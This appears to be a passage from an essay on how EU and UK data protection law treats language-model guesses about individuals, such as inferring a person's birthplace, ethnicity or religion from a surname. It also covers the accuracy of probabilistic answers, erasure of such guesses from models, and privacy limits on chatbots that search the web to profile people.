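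Under *Nowak*, whether information is about a person depends on its purpose and effect as well as its content. "About 70 per cent of people with this surname were born in Bulgaria" describes a group, but it may become information about a particular tenant if a letting agent asks about him and uses the figure to assess him. Wording an estimate as a group statistic helps a reader see what it is based on, but doesn't necessarily take it outside data protection law.

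It is harder to say whether the model itself contains personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any, because they break text into tokens and keep only statistical relationships between them. The EDPB disagreed in part. It thinks a model may have "absorbed" personal data in its parameters, so regulators should judge case by case. It counts a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data about people in the training data out of it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

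That test concerns people whose data the developer used in training. A model could still give a false birthplace for a man who appears nowhere in its training text. The EDPB's opinion also covers his situation, though less directly. The EDPB notes that developers often design models to draw conclusions about people other than those in the training data, and that the GDPR still applies to personal data collected when people use an anonymous model. Someone who types a stranger's name into a chatbot supplies such data, so the answer isn't exempt from the GDPR just because the model has no stored record of the stranger.

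In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing this definition as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. As Mondaq describes the proposal, whether information counts as personal data would depend on whether the organisation holding it could identify the person. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, on 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition. The proposal is not yet law, and in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

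### Religion, health and sexual orientation

The GDPR bans processing especially sensitive data, including religion, health, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, with some exceptions. For example, processing may be allowed if the person has given explicit consent or has clearly chosen to make the information public. A guess from a surname will rarely fit either exception.

In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, the Court of Justice considered whether information counts as sensitive if it only allows someone to deduce a sensitive trait. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare his private interests. An ethics commission published such declarations online, and they could include the name of a spouse or partner. The court held that this name could indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation, so publishing it counted as processing sensitive data. "Suchitra"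 was also a spouse's name, but it was false and suggested an ethnicity rather than a sexual orientation.

The Lithuanian declarations were supposed to be true, but a year later, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the court added that the ban applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. If courts apply this to chatbots, a developer couldn't defend a guess that a named man is gay by showing that the guess was wrong.

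British guidance is more lenient. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, whether a guess counts as sensitive depends on how certain it is and whether the organisation makes it deliberately. Another law firm, RPC, says in *ICO updates its guidance on AI and data protection* that it also matters whether someone is treated differently because of the guess. A recruitment model that marked down applicants whose names suggested a particular religion could therefore fall under the rules on sensitive data, even if it never recorded the religion.

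If the EU ruling is read broadly, anything that permits a good guess at ethnicity is sensitive. That would include almost every list of names, since Gemini 3 Flash could guess Florida voters' race correctly from their names and counties about 84 per cent of the time. As models improve, more kinds of ordinary information would become sensitive too. On a narrower reading, the ban would apply only when somebody draws or uses the inference. It would not cover a phone book, but it would still cover a chatbot that answers a question about one man's religion.

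An early draft of the Digital Omnibus reportedly went further and limited sensitive data to information that directly reveals a trait, which would have excluded most group-based guesses. *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (Brandstätter, 2025) reports that the Commission dropped the idea before publishing its proposal.

### What accuracy means for a probability

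Suppose that 70 per cent of people with a certain surname were born in Bulgaria, and a model is asked about one of them who was born in Portugal. If the model answers "He was born in Bulgaria", the answer is inaccurate. An answer of "Judging only by his surname, there is a 70 per cent chance that he was born in Bulgaria" is harder to classify. His birth in Portugal doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, just as a dry day doesn't show that a forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain was wrong.

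The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), separates two meanings of "accuracy" in *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). In data protection law, personal data is accurate if it isn't incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact. In statistics, accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are right. An AI system doesn't have to be right every time to comply with the law, because many of its outputs are meant as "statistically informed guesses" and not as facts. But the organisation must record that they are guesses, where the data came from, and which system produced them.

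This is close to a legal version of the labelled estimate. The guidance also lets people affected by a wrong inference ask to have evidence against it added to their record. If the man proves he was born in Portugal, a company that kept reporting the 70 per cent figure without mentioning his evidence would mislead people, even though the figure would still be right about his surname.

Even when a guess is labelled as a guess, it still needs to be statistically sound. The ICO says that a system must be accurate enough for its purpose, and warns that a method can have high overall accuracy and still be useless. If 90 per cent of emails are spam, a filter that marks everything as spam is 90 per cent accurate, but it can't tell spam from other email. Similarly, a program that calls everyone heterosexual would be right about most people without being able to tell them apart. The acceptable error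 rate also depends on the consequences of a mistake.

The guidance suits a company that keeps customer profiles better than a chatbot whose answer may disappear when the user closes the window. It is also under review because of a British data law passed in June 2025, and it doesn't bind EU regulators, who have taken a stricter line on general warnings. In May 2024 an EDPB task force reported on ChatGPT. It was concerned that users are likely to take the outputs as fact "regardless of their actual accuracy" (Hummel, *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*, 2024). It concluded that measures to make ChatGPT more transparent help to prevent misunderstanding but are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (Silicon Republic, *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB*, 2024).

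The British and European positions can be reconciled, because labelling a guess as an estimate within the answer changes what the model states, unlike a standing notice. The GDPR allows for this distinction, since accuracy depends on the purpose for which an organisation uses the data, and a labelled estimate serves a different purpose from a biography. However, neither the task force nor any court has ruled on such a label. It also wouldn't solve the problem of sensitive data, because a model that writes that a man is "probably Muslim, judging by his name" has still inferred his religion.

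The Irish Data Protection Commission's decisions on Holmen and Schrems could settle some of this, but it has given little indication of its view. In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, an account of five years of supervising AI. The report's observations on AI technologies have headings for transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none for accuracy.

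### A right to reasonable inferences

The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt think accuracy is too narrow a standard. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argue that data protection law gives people much more control over the data they hand over than over the conclusions organisations draw from it, even though the conclusions often affect them more. In a 2014 case about residence permits, for example, the Court of Justice held that applicants had a right to see their personal data but not the legal analysis officials based on it.

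Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputation, or that are hard to verify and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organisation would have to explain:

1. why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
3. whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

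People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. A landlord's software might guess from a tenant's surname how dependable he is. Even if good figures made the guess statistically reliable, a regulator could reject it because a surname isn't an acceptable basis for that judgement. Guessing his first language in order to greet him would probably not be high-risk.

The proposal depends mostly on what counts as "acceptable". Phelps's employer can meet the statistical requirement with accurate group averages, but the old disagreement about whether he may use them remains, and Lippert-Rasmussen and Mogensen would give a regulator different answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt can reply that lawmakers already settle such questions for particular uses, as the EU did when it stopped insurers from pricing by sex. That works for insurance, where a company sets its pricing method in advance.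 But a chatbot's developer can't justify every inference beforehand, because users decide what to ask. The developer could justify only rules for broad categories, such as allowing guesses about language and refusing guesses about honesty.

### Erasing a guess that is stored nowhere

A company can correct a wrong birthplace in a customer database by changing one field. A language model may have no such field to change, because it infers "Bulgaria" from the surname each time somebody asks.

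OpenAI's solution is to block the output. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that blocking only hides false information that the company still processes internally, and that nobody can be sure of complete erasure unless OpenAI retrains the whole model. This objection makes sense for a false story that has entered the training data. By default, OpenAI can use ChatGPT conversations to train later models, so the accusation against Holmen could in principle become part of a later model.

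But retraining wouldn't remove a guess that came from a surname. Since the man isn't in the training text, OpenAI has no document about him to delete. A new model would learn the same pattern from other people's biographies and guess Bulgaria again. Deletion would work only if OpenAI removed the connection between the surname and the country, which is accurate information about a group. Training the model to decline or filtering its answers is more practical.

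Correcting the training data wouldn't help him either. The ICO suggests that an error in training data may matter less than one in data that an organisation uses to take action about a person. A wrong address in a customer record can send a parcel to the wrong house, but the same error barely affects a model trained on many records.

People who want information about themselves erased from a model first have to find out whether the model holds it. Dimitri Staufer's *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) presents a test for this. For a fact about a person, such as their birthplace, the test compares the probability the model assigns to the true answer with the probabilities it assigns to false ones. It repeats this with different wordings and adjusts for answers that are likely in any case. If the true answer is consistently more probable, the model associates that fact with the person. Staufer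 tested 200 people on 15 models and found stronger associations in larger models and for people with a larger presence on the web.

The model may favour a true answer such as "Bulgaria" because of the man's surname alone, so an association isn't necessarily a memory. Running the test on other people with similar names could help to tell the two apart. If the model gives Bulgaria a probability of 70 per cent both for him and for them, it probably holds nothing specific about him. If it gives 95 per cent for him and 70 per cent for the rest, he has better grounds for asking OpenAI what it has stored. The method also requires the right answer, so the person has to reveal a fact to learn whether the model has it.

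### Looking people up

Online search seems to solve the accuracy problem. noyb acknowledges that ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI added search. A model that finds a man's birthplace on his own website doesn't have to guess it from his surname, and it can show the user the source.

For a private person, though, accurate answers may be worse than wrong ones. Research published in 2026 found that AI agents could build accurate profiles of private people cheaply. Facts that are harmless when scattered over several websites may be dangerous together, for instance to someone hiding from a violent former partner. Besides accuracy, the GDPR requires data minimisation, which means organisations must use no more personal data than they need. Most of the people who tried Staufer and Morehouse's tool wanted to be able to erase or correct what models generate about them.

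A company that looks someone up without consent will often rely on its "legitimate interest". Under the test the EDPB describes, that interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. There must be no less intrusive way to pursue it, and the person's interests and rights must not override it. Regulators should also consider what the person could reasonably expect, including whether he knows the information is online. This test makes it easy to defend checking a builder's trade registration before hiring him, but not compiling a new neighbour's employment history, relatives and old addresses out of curiosity, even if every detail is correct.

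The Digital Omnibus may shift this balance. Under the member states' text, a new Article 88bis would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. KIberblick notes that many developers already do so for training, though the legality of this practice is disputed. noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the article as almost unlimited permission and says its safeguards only repeat duties companies already have. Even if that is right, permission to process data doesn't remove the duty to keep it accurate, so Holmen's complaint would still apply.

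Before it searches, a chatbot can reduce the conflict by asking why the user wants to know. If an employer needs to confirm a professional licence, the chatbot can check a public register and collect nothing else. If the user has no particular reason, answering "I don't know" satisfies both principles, because the chatbot says nothing false about the person and collects no new data.
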